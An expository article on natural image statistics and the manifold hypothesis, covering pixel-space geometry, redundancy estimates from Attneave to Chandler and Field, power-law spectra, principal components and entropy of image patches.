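# Natural image statistics and the claim that images lie near a low-dimensional manifold

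## Images as points in a high-dimensional space

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, and photographs of the world, or natural images, make up a tiny fraction of all possible grids. Natural image statistics is the study of the regularities these photographs share, how strong they are, and what an eye, a brain or a computer program could gain by relying on them. The field grew out of psychology and neuroscience in the 1950s, and engineers who compress pictures, or train networks to recognise and generate them, now draw on it as well. People often sum up its findings by saying that natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold, which is known as the manifold hypothesis. This hypothesis combines several claims that take some geometry to tell apart, and evidence for one need not be evidence for another.

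### Pixel space

An 8×8 patch of a black-and-white photograph has 64 pixels, each with a whole-number value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Listed in a row, the 64 values are the coordinates of a single point, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. Pixel space contains all such points, and its number of coordinates, here 64, is the ambient dimension. A 224×224 colour image, a common input size for image-recognition networks, has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so its ambient dimension is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528.

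The 256 grey levels set how finely each axis is marked, but they do not add dimensions. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) mistakenly counts them as coordinates in its formula for the space of grey images. The number of levels does affect how many different images are possible. There are 256⁶⁴ different 8×8 patches, about 10¹⁵⁴, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. For the colour image, the count has more than 362,000 digits.

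Two points in pixel space are close when the images differ little pixel by pixel, which is not the same as looking alike. Shifting a picture of fine black and white stripes sideways by one stripe flips every pixel between black and white, though a viewer would hardly notice. The straight line between two photographs is also a poor guide to resemblance, because its midpoint is their average, which usually looks like a double exposure rather than a third photograph.

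### Attneave, Barlow and redundancy

The first attempts to measure how little of this space pictures occupy did not involve manifolds. In *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (1954), the psychologist Fred Attneave divided a picture of an ink bottle on the corner of a desk into a grid of 80 by 50 cells, each white, black or brown. Six people guessed the colours cell by cell, trying again after each mistake until they were right. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but they made between 13 and 26, mostly where a contour began or changed direction. From the errors, Attneave estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits of information (one bit settles one yes-or-no question with even odds), out of a possible 6,340. The picture was therefore 97.5 to 99.5 per cent redundant, meaning that nearly all of it could be predicted from the rest. A picture in three flat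 colours is much easier to predict than a photograph, and Attneave admitted that the method suited only "simple and somewhat contrived situations".

Attneave also had two assistants make a picture without redundancy, in which each of 19,600 cells was black or white according to a table of random numbers. No cell's color can be predicted from the others, yet the left half looks much like the right half. Viewers see an even texture and ignore the individual cells. Nearly every point in pixel space is an image that looks like this one.

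The retina also has a vast number of possible states. Attneave took it to have four million cones, each firing or not firing, which allows about 10^1,200,000 states, far too many for a brain to keep a separate neuron for each. On this view, perception partly consists of describing the scene economically. The physiologist Horace Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, applied this idea to nerves. He proposed that the relays along a sensory pathway recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. If messages carry $H$ bits on average, last a time $T$ and travel down a channel that can carry $C$ bits per second, their redundancy is $1 - H/(CT)$, the unused share of the channel's capacity. A good code uses few nerve impulses for common messages and more for rare ones.

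Such a code depends on which messages are common. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) point out in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* that the hypothesis is incomplete until someone specifies a probability distribution over the inputs. Researchers studying neurons mostly do this by computing statistics from large sets of example images.

### The curse of dimensionality

The same question arises in machine learning, where the problem is how many examples a program needs to learn. *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), explains it by counting. Suppose a quantity depends on one variable, and ten ranges of that variable matter. Ten examples, one per range, are enough. Two variables give 100 cells to cover, three give 1,000, and $d$ variables with $v$ ranges each give $v^d$. An 8×8 patch with only ten ranges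 per pixel has 10⁶⁴ cells, so any collection of photographs would cover only a tiny fraction of them. This exponential growth, with dimension, in the data needed to learn an arbitrary function or density is called the curse of dimensionality.

If images lie near a low-dimensional surface, as the manifold hypothesis claims, a learner has to cover only that surface, and the exponent in $v^d$ shrinks accordingly. How fast learning then goes depends on further assumptions.

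Structure in the function being learned can also make it possible to learn from limited examples in a high-dimensional space. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville give the example of a checkerboard with many more squares than there are training examples. A learner that assumes only that nearby points have similar answers has no basis for predicting the colors of squares that contain no example, but a learner that assumes the pattern repeats can fill in the whole board. The second learner succeeds without any reduction in the board's dimension. Success at learning from limited images is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that the images are low-dimensional.

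### Manifolds, and what "near" means

A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved set that looks locally like flat space of some fixed dimension. The Earth's surface, for example, curves through three dimensions, but it looks flat up close, and two numbers are enough to specify a position on it. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of coordinates needed to describe positions locally within it.

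Now roll a sheet of paper loosely into a scroll. The ambient dimension is three and the intrinsic dimension is two. Two points on neighbouring turns can be a few millimetres apart through the air and half a metre apart along the paper. Next, add noise by moving every point a tenth of a millimetre in a random direction. The points now fill a thin shell around the sheet, and the shell, strictly speaking, is three-dimensional. "Near a manifold" means this: the data stay inside a thin neighbourhood of the surface without lying exactly on it. In *An approach to Fisher-Rao metric for infinite dimensional non-parametric information geometry* (2025), the condition takes the form

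$$\int_{\mathbb{R}^n \setminus N_\delta(M)} f(x)\,dx \approx 0,$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the data and $N_\delta(M)$ is everything within a small distance $\delta$ of the manifold $M$. Almost no probability is left outside the shell.

When points lie only near a surface, their measured dimension depends on scale. At distances below a tenth of a millimetre, the scroll looks three-dimensional because the noise spreads in all directions. Between that distance and the gap separating the turns, it looks two-dimensional. At larger distances the turns blur into a solid roll, and it looks three-dimensional again. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle-physics paper, gives a simpler example in which noisy points along a curve look one-dimensional from afar, then two- and three-dimensional as the noise comes into view.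 *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) likewise holds that real images concentrate near a manifold with some thickness, and that the idealised surface is a good approximation only at noise levels well above that thickness. It calls the claim that the surface has few dimensions "an empirical and conjectural premise".

The manifold hypothesis rules nothing out unless the manifold is restricted in some way, because a one-dimensional curve that is long and wiggly enough can pass through every photograph ever taken. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) therefore caps the manifold's volume and sets a minimum for its reach. The reach is the largest distance within which every point off the manifold has a single nearest point on it, so a manifold that bends sharply or nearly touches itself has a small reach. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013), Fefferman,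 Mitter and Narayanan asked how many samples are needed to test the hypothesis, which a finite sample can do only once limits of this kind are fixed.

In practice most people use the word "manifold" more loosely. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville let the dimension vary from place to place and count a figure eight as a manifold, although its crossing point rules it out under the mathematical definition. Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, think the manifold hypothesis is misnamed. Three lines that meet in a Y form a one-dimensional set that is not a manifold, while a 999,999-dimensional sphere in a million-dimensional space is a manifold but is not low-dimensional. They find it plausible that images are low-dimensional, but see little reason to expect most real data to meet the strict definition of a manifold.

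### The everyday argument

The usual case for the hypothesis needs no measurements. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. Pixels picked at random never look like a scene.
2. A small change of light, position or viewpoint turns a natural image into another natural image.
3. Only a few independent changes of this kind exist.

So natural images form a connected set with few dimensions. *Machine Learning Basics* states the first two premises explicitly, but the third tends to be implicit in the examples.

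Natural images occupy a tiny fraction of pixel space, but this alone does not show that they lie near a low-dimensional manifold. For example, the 8×8 patches whose pixel values all stay in the lower half of the range take up only 2⁻⁶⁴ of the space, roughly one part in 18 billion billion. A random draw would almost never land among them, yet their dimension is the full 64 because every pixel can still vary freely. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville concede that concentration alone does not establish a manifold. Measurements of correlation and entropy only quantify this concentration.

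The second premise is about neighbouring images. *The Manifold Perspective on Representation Learning*, a draft chapter for the same textbook, defines the local dimension as the number of independent ways a tiny change can turn one probable image into another. For example, a lamp can dim, an object can rotate, or the whole frame can move a tenth of a pixel to the left. Such paths between images clearly exist, but it is less clear whether they join all images into one set. The textbook suggests that human faces and cat faces may lie on separate manifolds. Brown and colleagues found in 2023 that many common image datasets fit a union of disconnected manifolds better than a single one, with a different estimated dimension for each class, according to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026). This may be partly due to how the datasets are collected. A camera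 can pan continuously from a face to a cat, and every frame on the way is a photograph, but a collection sorted into faces and cats leaves those frames out. Dimension estimates for each class and studies of the shapes that small patches trace out are relevant to this premise.

Everything then depends on the third, which holds by construction in some laboratory sets. One widely used set has 698 pictures of a sculpted face, 64×64 pixels each, in which only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one) vary, so the dimension should be three. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports estimates for these pictures from eight methods, ranging from 3.5 to 25.7, with six below 6. Since the methods differ this much when the answer is known, a single estimate for photographs in general deserves some caution.

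An ordinary street scene can also change in far more than three ways. Each leaf on a tree can turn on its own, each turn gives another natural image, and camera noise adds a little spread in every direction. By the reasoning of the second premise, the dimension of such a scene could be very large. Nearest-neighbour estimates and the error of the best denoiser at a given noise level test whether the dimension is small, but they do not test smoothness. *3L-D* (2026), which introduces a set of low-light photographs, concludes from a low estimated dimension that the clean images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, while noting that its estimators tend to give values that are too low in high dimensions.

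### Four statements that sound alike

"Images are low-dimensional" can mean any of four things, and different measurements support each.

Images fill a small volume of the space of all possible images. Entropy measures how small that volume is, but the region may still have as many dimensions as the whole space. For example, patches restricted to dark pixels fill a small volume, yet they have full dimension because each pixel can still vary independently within the dark range.

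*Images lie near a flat subspace.* As points in pixel space, images form a cloud that is wide in a few directions and thin in the rest. These directions can be found from the covariances between pixels. The covariance of two pixels is the average, over many images, of the product of their deviations from their own means. It is large and positive when the two tend to be bright together. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9. Plotted against each other, their values form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. The variance along the diagonal (both brighter or both darker) is 1.9, and the variance across it (one brighter, the other darker) is 0.1. The covariance matrix is the table of covariances for all pairs of pixels. Its eigenvectors are these two directions, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. Keeping only the position along the diagonal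 preserves 95 per cent of the variance with half the numbers. For any number of pixels, the mean squared error of the best flat approximation with a given number of dimensions equals the sum of the eigenvalues left out.

*Each image can be built from few features.* In the simplest case, the points form a star of thin spikes through a common centre. For example, points scattered evenly along the three axes of ordinary space, each on one axis only, have three equal covariance eigenvalues, so no plane fits them well. But each point can be located by its axis and one number. With 100 features, five in use at a time, the points lie on about 75 million flat five-dimensional pieces, all described by the same 100 features. Sparse coding looks for this kind of structure. The spikes do not form a manifold, because they cross at the centre.

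One reading of the claim is that images lie near a single curved surface, like a rolled-up sheet. Covariance can greatly overestimate the dimension of such a surface. For example, when a single bright dot slides along a row of 64 pixels, one number, the dot's position, describes every image. But the 64 images with the dot centred on a pixel are all equally far apart, the smallest flat set that contains them has 63 dimensions, and their covariance has 63 identical non-zero eigenvalues. A good deal of the variation in photographs is of this kind, because objects move and edges shift. Studies of patch geometry look for such surfaces directly, and nearest-neighbour methods try to estimate their dimension without flattening them first.

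## Correlated pixels and the power spectrum

Images lie near a flat subspace if the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix fall fast enough. For photographs, these eigenvalues follow almost directly from the power spectrum, which engineers and vision scientists have measured since the 1950s.

Nearby pixels usually have similar brightness, and the spectrum reflects this. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, measured how well one pixel can be guessed from those around it in pictures of a New Jersey wood. The best guess from only the pixel directly above or below had a typical error of nearly 70 per cent of a pixel's typical deviation from the mean. Using all eight neighbours reduced the error to about 50 per cent, and adding the next ring of pixels reduced it only to 45 per cent.

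The power spectrum describes correlations at every distance at once. It treats an image as a sum of gratings, which are patterns of smoothly alternating light and dark stripes. Each grating has a frequency (how many stripes fit across the picture, or into one degree of the visual field), an orientation, an amplitude and a phase (the position of its stripes). The power at a frequency is the squared amplitude, and the power spectrum is this power averaged over a set of images.

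### Measuring the spectrum

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, analysed six 256×256-pixel photographs of scenes in England and Greece without buildings or roads. In all six, the amplitude fell roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is the frequency, so the power fell roughly as $1/f^2$. Field did not try to ensure that the scenes were typical, and expected some scenes, such as a field of grass or the night sky, to deviate from this pattern.

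Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, used a larger set from a single place, the wood in New Jersey in springtime. They took the logarithm of each pixel's intensity and subtracted the image's average, which removes the overall level of sunlight. They then split each image into gratings, squared the amplitudes, and averaged over all images and orientations. Lens blur weakens the highest frequencies while camera noise adds power there, so they combined 45 pictures from a wide lens with 25 from a longer one. The power followed the law

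$$S(f) = \frac{A}{f^{\,2-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = 0.19 \pm 0.01,$$

over about 2.5 decades, a 300-fold range of frequencies. The constant $A$ sets the overall contrast. Most of the pictures show the view from a trail, because deer ticks carrying Lyme disease lived in the undergrowth, and Ruderman warned that this may have biased their content.

The exponent varies between scenes. For beaches, Ruderman found $\eta \approx -0.3$, so the power falls faster, as $1/f^{2.3}$. Simoncelli (2008), in *Capturing Visual Image Properties with Probabilistic Models*, obtained exponents slightly above 2 for New York street scenes, while Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009), in *Natural Image Statistics*, report that more thorough investigations give values nearer 1.8 or 1.9. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a value close to 2 for patches from the van Hateren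 collection of outdoor photographs. All these figures average over orientation, which hides, for instance, that horizontal and vertical gratings have more power than oblique ones in the woodland pictures.

### Why a power law means invariance to scale

Suppose a photographer steps back until a surface is twice as far away. Every grating on the surface now has twice the frequency. Field asked which spectrum would look the same afterwards. In the plane of all frequencies, those close to $f$ form a ring with circumference $2\pi f$, so if the power falls as $k/f^2$, the total between $f_0$ and $2f_0$ is

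$$\int_{f_0}^{2f_0} \frac{k}{f^2}\, 2\pi f \, df = 2\pi k \ln 2.$$

The total power in an octave, or doubling of frequency, does not depend on the starting frequency, so shifting the whole spectrum up by an octave leaves it unchanged.

When $\eta$ is not zero, the match also requires multiplying the contrast by a constant after rescaling. In the woodland images, power drops by a factor of $2^{1.81}$, about 3.5, each time the frequency doubles, whatever the starting frequency. Simoncelli points out that only power laws keep their shape under rescaling in this way. An exponential decay does not, because it has a characteristic frequency.

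Ruderman also tested scale invariance beyond the spectrum by averaging the log intensity over square blocks of up to 32×32 pixels and plotting how often each value occurred. After he rescaled the curves to the same width, they matched for all block sizes. They also had much longer tails than a Gaussian, the bell curve that averages of many independent quantities approach. The largest blocks average about a thousand pixels, so their curve would be close to Gaussian unless the pixels were correlated over long distances. The measured $\eta$ implies that the spread of block averages should shrink with block width $N$ as about $N^{-0.1}$, but it shrank as $N^{-0.2}$. Ruderman called this "something of a mystery" and suspected that the scaling is not perfect or not the same in all directions.

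Scale invariance is a property of a collection of images, so a single photograph need not look like an enlargement of its own details. The invariance also has to fail at scales near the size of a pixel and near the size of the whole image.

### Objects that hide one another

Ruderman's first explanation was that objects appear at many angular sizes because they can stand at any distance from the camera, and things like trees and rocks also vary in physical size. In 1997 he gave a fuller account based on occlusion, the hiding of one object by another. It uses the dead-leaves model, which Georges Matheron had introduced in 1968 to study materials. Flat shapes, each with its own uniform brightness, fall at random positions and cover whatever lies beneath them. Two pixels have the same brightness if they lie on the same visible leaf and unrelated brightnesses otherwise, so their covariance is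 proportional to the chance that one leaf shows at both. If leaf sizes follow a power law, this chance falls with the distance between the pixels without any preferred scale, and the spectrum is also a power law.

According to *The dead leaves model*, the number of leaves of radius $r$ falls as $r^{-3}$ in the strictly scale-invariant version. Each octave of sizes then has a quarter as many leaves as the octave below it, but each leaf has four times the area, so the leaves in every octave have the same total area. Ruderman left the exponent free, which allows spectra with nonzero $\eta$. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) notes that the model also reproduces the joint distribution of pairs of pixels, which a spectrum alone does not determine.

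It is less clear which part of the model produces the spectrum. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) extends the model to leaves of any transparency. When leaf sizes follow a power law, transparency only multiplies the correlations by a constant, so transparent leaves produce the same kind of spectrum as opaque ones. This suggests that the spectrum depends on the sizes and not on occlusion. *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* instead attributes the scaling to the edges of objects. The spectrum of a single uniform region is flat at frequencies too low to resolve the region and falls, on average, as $1/f^3$ at high ones. The slope for a whole image is a weighted mean of the slopes of its regions, and the paper argues that this mean is consistent with scaling for a wide variety of size distributions.

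Neither explanation requires images to have few degrees of freedom. Each visible leaf in a dead-leaves picture has its own position, size and brightness, and there are very many small leaves.

### From frequencies to principal components

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are also known as principal components. If the statistics of a set of images do not depend on position, the principal components are gratings, as Hyvärinen and colleagues prove in a few lines. Take a single row of pixels. Position-independence means that the covariance of the pixels at $x$ and $x'$ is some function $c(x'-x)$ of the displacement between them, with $c(-z) = c(z)$. An eigenvector is a pattern that the covariance matrix multiplies by a number without changing its shape. To test a grating $\sin(\omega x + \alpha)$, apply the matrix to it, write $x' = x + z$, and expand the sine of the sum:

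$$\sum_z c(z)\sin(\omega x+\alpha+\omega z) = \sin(\omega x+\alpha)\sum_z c(z)\cos\omega z \;+\; \cos(\omega x+\alpha)\sum_z c(z)\sin\omega z.$$

In the last sum, the term for each $z$ cancels the term for $-z$. What remains is the original grating multiplied by

$$\lambda(\omega) = \sum_z c(z)\cos\omega z,$$

which is its eigenvalue. The phase $\alpha$ does not appear in it, so a grating and its shifted copies share one eigenvalue. By a result known as the Wiener–Khinchin theorem, this sum is the average power at frequency $\omega$. The list of eigenvalues is therefore the power spectrum, sorted from largest to smallest. The same argument works in two dimensions.

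The proof is exact only if the row wraps around at its ends, since otherwise pixels near the border have fewer neighbours on one side, but in practice it is a good approximation. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) computed the principal components of 400,000 natural patches of 16×16 pixels, and they look like gratings. The principal components of patches from a hand-drawn picture of a tiger also look like gratings, which suggests that the gratings come from position-independence and reveal little about photographs. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) found that splitting a set of images into gratings makes their measured covariance matrix diagonal, with entries that fall as a power law. This shows that the gratings are uncorrelated, but not that they are statistically independent, as the paper describes them.

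To rank the gratings, count them. In a square image, each grating completes a whole number of cycles horizontally and vertically, so the possible frequencies form a grid of points, with one principal component per point on average. The number of points within distance $f$ of the centre is about $\pi f^2$. The $n$-th largest eigenvalue therefore belongs to a frequency near $\sqrt{n/\pi}$, and its size is

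$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-(1-\eta/2)}.$$

For $\eta = 0$, this is $1/n$.

### The linear dimension of a 256×256 image

A 256×256 grey image has 65,536 pixels, so it has 65,536 principal components. A common way to reduce the eigenvalues to a single count of dimensions is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_n \lambda_n\right)^2}{\sum_n \lambda_n^2}.$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is $k$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of the rank (the number of non-zero eigenvalues), because slightly shrinking one of the $k$ eigenvalues lowers the ratio to between $k-1$ and $k$. The table compares the ratio with two other measures, assuming that the power law holds exactly down to the last component.

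| Power falls as | Eigenvalues fall as | Variance in the top 1% (655 components) | Components needed for 95% of variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/f^{1.81}$ (woodland) | $n^{-0.905}$ | 47% | 45,800 | 219 |
| $1/f^{2}$ | $n^{-1}$ | 61% | 36,600 | 83 |
| $1/f^{2.3}$ (beach) | $n^{-1.15}$ | 79% | 15,900 | 25 |
| $1/f^{2.76}$ | $n^{-1.38}$ | 94% | 900 | 8 |

For the $1/n$ spectrum, the top 1 per cent of components hold about 60 per cent of the variance. The dimension is 83 by the participation ratio, which squares the eigenvalues and so gives most of the weight to the few largest. It is 36,600 by the 95 per cent variance threshold, which depends on the long tail of small eigenvalues. Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.38 cuts the participation ratio by a factor of ten and the threshold count by a factor of forty.

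How the participation ratio changes with pixel count depends on whether the exponent is above 1. If it is, the sum of $n^{-\alpha}$ converges, and *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) notes that the participation ratio stays of order one however many pixels there are. With an exponent of 1.38, it never exceeds 8.4. If the eigenvalues fall exactly as $1/n$, their sum keeps growing with the logarithm of the pixel count, so the participation ratio for the same scenes would rise with camera resolution, from 83 at 256×256 pixels to about 127 at 1024×1024.

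Measured exponents fall on both sides of this boundary. The woodland and street spectra give values close to 1. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) found 1.35 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, by fitting the eigenvalues ranked 11 to 200, and warns that the slope depends on which ranks are fitted. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reports exponents of no more than 1.5 for various image collections, leaving out the ten or so largest eigenvalues, which do not follow the power law. The participation ratio depends mostly on those eigenvalues, so computing it from a fitted slope is risky. Karimian, Mohades and Lederer (2026), in *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?*, measured exponents from 1.24 to 1.85 on patches between 8×8 and 32×32 pixels, and the exponent fell towards 1 as the patches grew. This suggests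 that the exponent in the bottom row of the table may be too high for a full 256×256 photograph.

Even in that row, 94 per cent of the variance is not enough for a sharp image. The leading 655 components are the gratings with up to about 14 cycles across the picture. Keeping only those leaves a blurred image with roughly as much detail as a 26×26 thumbnail, and the missing 6 per cent of the variance includes the sharp edges.

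### A flattened ellipsoid is not a subspace

The eigenvalues of photographs decline without the sudden drop to a low floor that would appear if the data lay in a flat subspace with a little noise added. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) describes the eigenvalues of face photographs and of patches from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as a continuous hierarchy without a clear separation. Karimian and colleagues found that a power law fits patch spectra 2.4 to 20 times better than an exponential, which would fall off much more steeply. Some eigenvalues are exactly zero when a collection has fewer images than each image has pixels, but these zeros result from the size of the collection.

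The spectrum describes an ellipsoid that extends in all 65,536 dimensions. If variance falls as $1/n$, its longest axis is 256 times as long as its shortest, and if variance falls as $1/n^{1.38}$, about 2,100 times as long. No axis has zero length, and any cutoff between long and short axes is a choice.

The low-variance directions also matter collectively. Karimian and colleagues considered image generators that produce only the leading principal components and fill the others with noise. They fitted a statistical model to 8×8 colour patches, kept only the directions whose variance exceeded a chosen noise level, and added noise of that level to both the real and truncated versions to hide finer detail. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the two still differed by 0.16 to 0.56. Under a power law, the directions just below the noise level are about as numerous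 as those above it, and their small contributions add up. The number of directions above the noise level depends on that level, so it is not a fixed dimension either.

A stricter test uses images that share only the power spectrum of photographs. One method starts from random numbers, multiplies the amplitude of each grating by the square root of the power that photographs have at its frequency, and adds the gratings up. Another takes a photograph and replaces the phase of every grating with a random one. This spectrum-matched noise has the same eigenvalues as photographs, so every number in the table is the same for both. Simoncelli reports that the first method always produces images of clouds, and that randomising the phases of a photograph completely destroys its appearance. When Hyvärinen and colleagues swapped the phases of two photographs but kept the amplitudes, each result looked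 more like the photograph that supplied its phases.

In the first recipe, all the gratings vary independently, so the noise fills the whole ellipsoid, and no surface of lower dimension holds any of its probability. It also has the highest entropy of any distribution with this covariance. Yet the noise, like photographs, has 94 per cent of its variance in 1 per cent of its components, so that figure does not show that photographs lie near a low-dimensional manifold. A long list of large eigenvalues does not rule out a thin, curved set either. One number describes the bright dot sliding along a row of 64 pixels, even though 63 of the 64 covariance eigenvalues are equal.

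Maillard and Goldt used spectrum-matched noise as a control. They split a collection of celebrity portraits into two halves, divided out the power law, and found the strongest pattern of correlation between gratings in each half. With enough portraits, the two patterns agreed. When they randomised the phases, which left the spectrum unchanged, the agreement stayed near zero however many images they used. Gratings would be uncorrelated if the images' statistics were the same at every position, but portraits usually have the face in the middle.

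The long tails that Ruderman found also distinguish the woodland images from Gaussian noise, in which every weighted sum of pixels follows a bell curve. The images have more areas of nearly uniform brightness than such noise and more abrupt changes in brightness, as one would expect of objects with edges. Ruderman compared the set of natural images to beer foam, a thin meshwork of fluid that spreads throughout the space but takes up almost no volume. Averaging the foam over its depth would show where the fluid is denser but hide the bubbles. A covariance matrix loses structure in the same way, because it is also an average.

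## Entropy and how much of the space images fill

Photographs must have lower entropy than Gaussian noise with the same power spectrum, because that noise has the highest entropy their covariance allows. The difference measures all the structure that the power spectrum leaves out. It is hard to estimate because it depends on the probabilities of whole images, while the spectrum depends only on pairs of pixels.

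### The effective number of images

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify an image. Numbering $M$ equally likely images takes $\log_2 M$ bits, so a set of 1,024 has an entropy of 10 bits. When the images have different probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

and $2^H$ is the effective number of images, meaning the number of equally likely images that would have the same entropy. This average can hide a lopsided collection. Suppose a plain grey patch turns up half the time, and $2^{20}$ other patches, about a million, share the other half equally. The entropy is 11 bits and the effective number is 2,048, although half of all draws come from the pool of a million. Photographs are lopsided too, since nearly uniform patches are common and any particular tangle of twigs is rare.

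The effective number also depends on how finely the camera records brightness. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, give the relation for one smoothly distributed quantity sorted into narrow bins of width $\Delta$:

$$H_\Delta \approx h - \log_2 \Delta,$$

where $h$ depends on the distribution but not on the bins. Halving the bin width adds one bit. If every pixel in an image behaves this way, going from 16 to 256 grey levels adds four bits per pixel. An image that takes up 4 bits per pixel and has an entropy of 2 is 50 per cent redundant. At 256 levels the same scene takes up 8 bits and has an entropy of 6, which makes it 25 per cent redundant. Redundancy percentages from studies with different numbers of grey levels are therefore not directly comparable.

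Counting how often each image occurs would give the entropy directly, but this is impractical for all but the smallest patches. Ruderman notes that even a 4×4 patch with 16 grey levels has more than 10¹⁹ possible versions. In early work on television, Kretzmer (1952) instead tabulated the brightness of single pixels and the correlations between pairs of pixels, and estimated the redundancy to be at least about 3 bits per pixel.

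### Guessing missing pixels

People know more about photographs than a table of pixel pairs contains. Attneave had used this knowledge with a picture in three flat colours. Kersten (1987), in *Predictability and redundancy of natural images*, applied a similar idea to eight pictures of 128×128 pixels with 16 grey levels (4 bits per pixel uncompressed). Observers restored missing pixels by guessing their grey levels.

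Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown in 1951 how to turn guesses about English text into bounds on its entropy. Let $q_i$ be the share of pixels that a viewer gets right on the $i$-th guess, with $q_{17} = 0$. The entropy of a pixel, given what the viewer can see, then satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{16} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{16} q_i \log_2 q_i.$$

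The upper bound follows from imagining that the viewer has an identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could reconstruct the whole picture from the number of guesses each pixel took, so a pixel needs no more bits on average than its guess number does. The lower bound is the extreme case in which the viewer always narrows the choice to some number of equally likely grey levels, and it holds for a viewer who guesses from most to least likely. If 60 per cent of pixels took one guess, 20 per cent two, 10 per cent three and 10 per cent four, the entropy would lie between 1.0 and about 1.57 bits per pixel.

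Kersten's redundancy estimates ranged from 46 per cent for a complicated picture of foliage to 74 per cent for a face. Out of 4 bits per pixel, that leaves about 2.2 for the foliage and 1.0 for the face. When the pictures were almost complete, a simple program that guessed each missing pixel from its nearest neighbours did as well as people, which suggests people were relying more on local smoothness than on knowledge of faces or leaves. The program did worse than people on noisy pictures.

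The guesses in almost complete pictures bias the estimate of redundancy upward. The entropy of a picture is the sum of the bits that each pixel adds to the pixels already specified, and a pixel is easier to guess when its neighbours on every side are visible than when only those earlier pixels are. If two pixels always match, for example, each is perfectly predictable from the other, so guessing gives zero bits for both, yet one of them still has to be specified. Human mistakes bias the estimate downward, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

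### The reverse birthday problem

*Estimates of the information content and dimensionality of natural scenes from proximity distributions* (Chandler and Field, 2007) used distances between patches instead of human guesses. Chandler and Field compared their method to the birthday problem run in reverse. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about even, because a year has only 365 days. Someone who didn't know the length of the year could estimate it from how many people it takes to find a match. Similarly, if patches start to repeat after few draws, the effective number of patches must be small.

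Exact repeats of 8×8 patches are far too rare to wait for, so Chandler and Field measured near misses. They picked target patches, drew $N$ other patches of the same kind, and recorded the distance from each target to its closest neighbour. Suppose the patches spread evenly through a region of volume $V$ in a space of $n$ pixels. Each patch then has a volume of about $V/N$ to itself, so the distance $r$ to the nearest one satisfies

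$$c_n r^n \approx \frac{V}{N}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \log_2 V \approx \log_2 N + n\log_2 r + \log_2 c_n,$$

where $c_n$ is the volume of an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1. With whole-number grey levels, every possible patch occupies a cube of volume 1, so $V$ is the number of patches and $\log_2 V$ is the entropy. For uneven distributions, averaging $\log_2 r$ over many targets gives an effective volume. Any structure that brings patches closer together lowers the estimate, whether or not it affects the covariance.

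Chandler and Field tested the method on 3×3 patches of known entropy, then applied it to 8×8 patches of white noise, spectrum-matched noise and natural scenes.

| 8×8 patches | Bits per pixel | Bits per patch | Effective number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 7.0 | 448 | 10¹³⁵ |
| Spectrum-matched noise | 5.1 | 326 | 10⁹⁸ |
| Natural scenes | 2.9 | 186 | 10⁵⁶ |

The white noise has less than 8 bits of entropy per pixel because its pixel values follow a bell curve, so values near the middle of the range are more common.

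The estimate of 186 bits per patch for natural scenes is an extrapolation. Chandler and Field drew fewer than $2^{20}$ patches, about a million, but if the estimate is right, finding a near-duplicate of a given patch would take about $2^{186}$ draws. They therefore had to extend the curve of distance against sample size through more than 160 further doublings. The estimates for the two kinds of noise can be checked independently, because the entropy of Gaussian noise follows from its covariance eigenvalues, with each direction contributing $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\lambda_n)$ bits. No such formula exists for scenes. An error of half a bit per pixel would look small in the table, but it would change the effective number of patches by a factor of four billion. Neural networks that learn the probabilities of whole images can now estimate entropy without this extrapolation.

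Graham and Field (2009) estimate in *Natural Images* that 8×8 scene patches have about 40 per cent of the entropy of white noise, and larger patches a still lower share. They also estimate that only one white-noise patch in 10⁹⁰ would have the basic statistics of a scene. The second estimate depends on the choice of noise, and would be one in 10⁷⁹ using the entropies in the table or one in 10⁹⁸ if the noise used all 256 grey levels equally.

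### Pairs of pixels and larger groups

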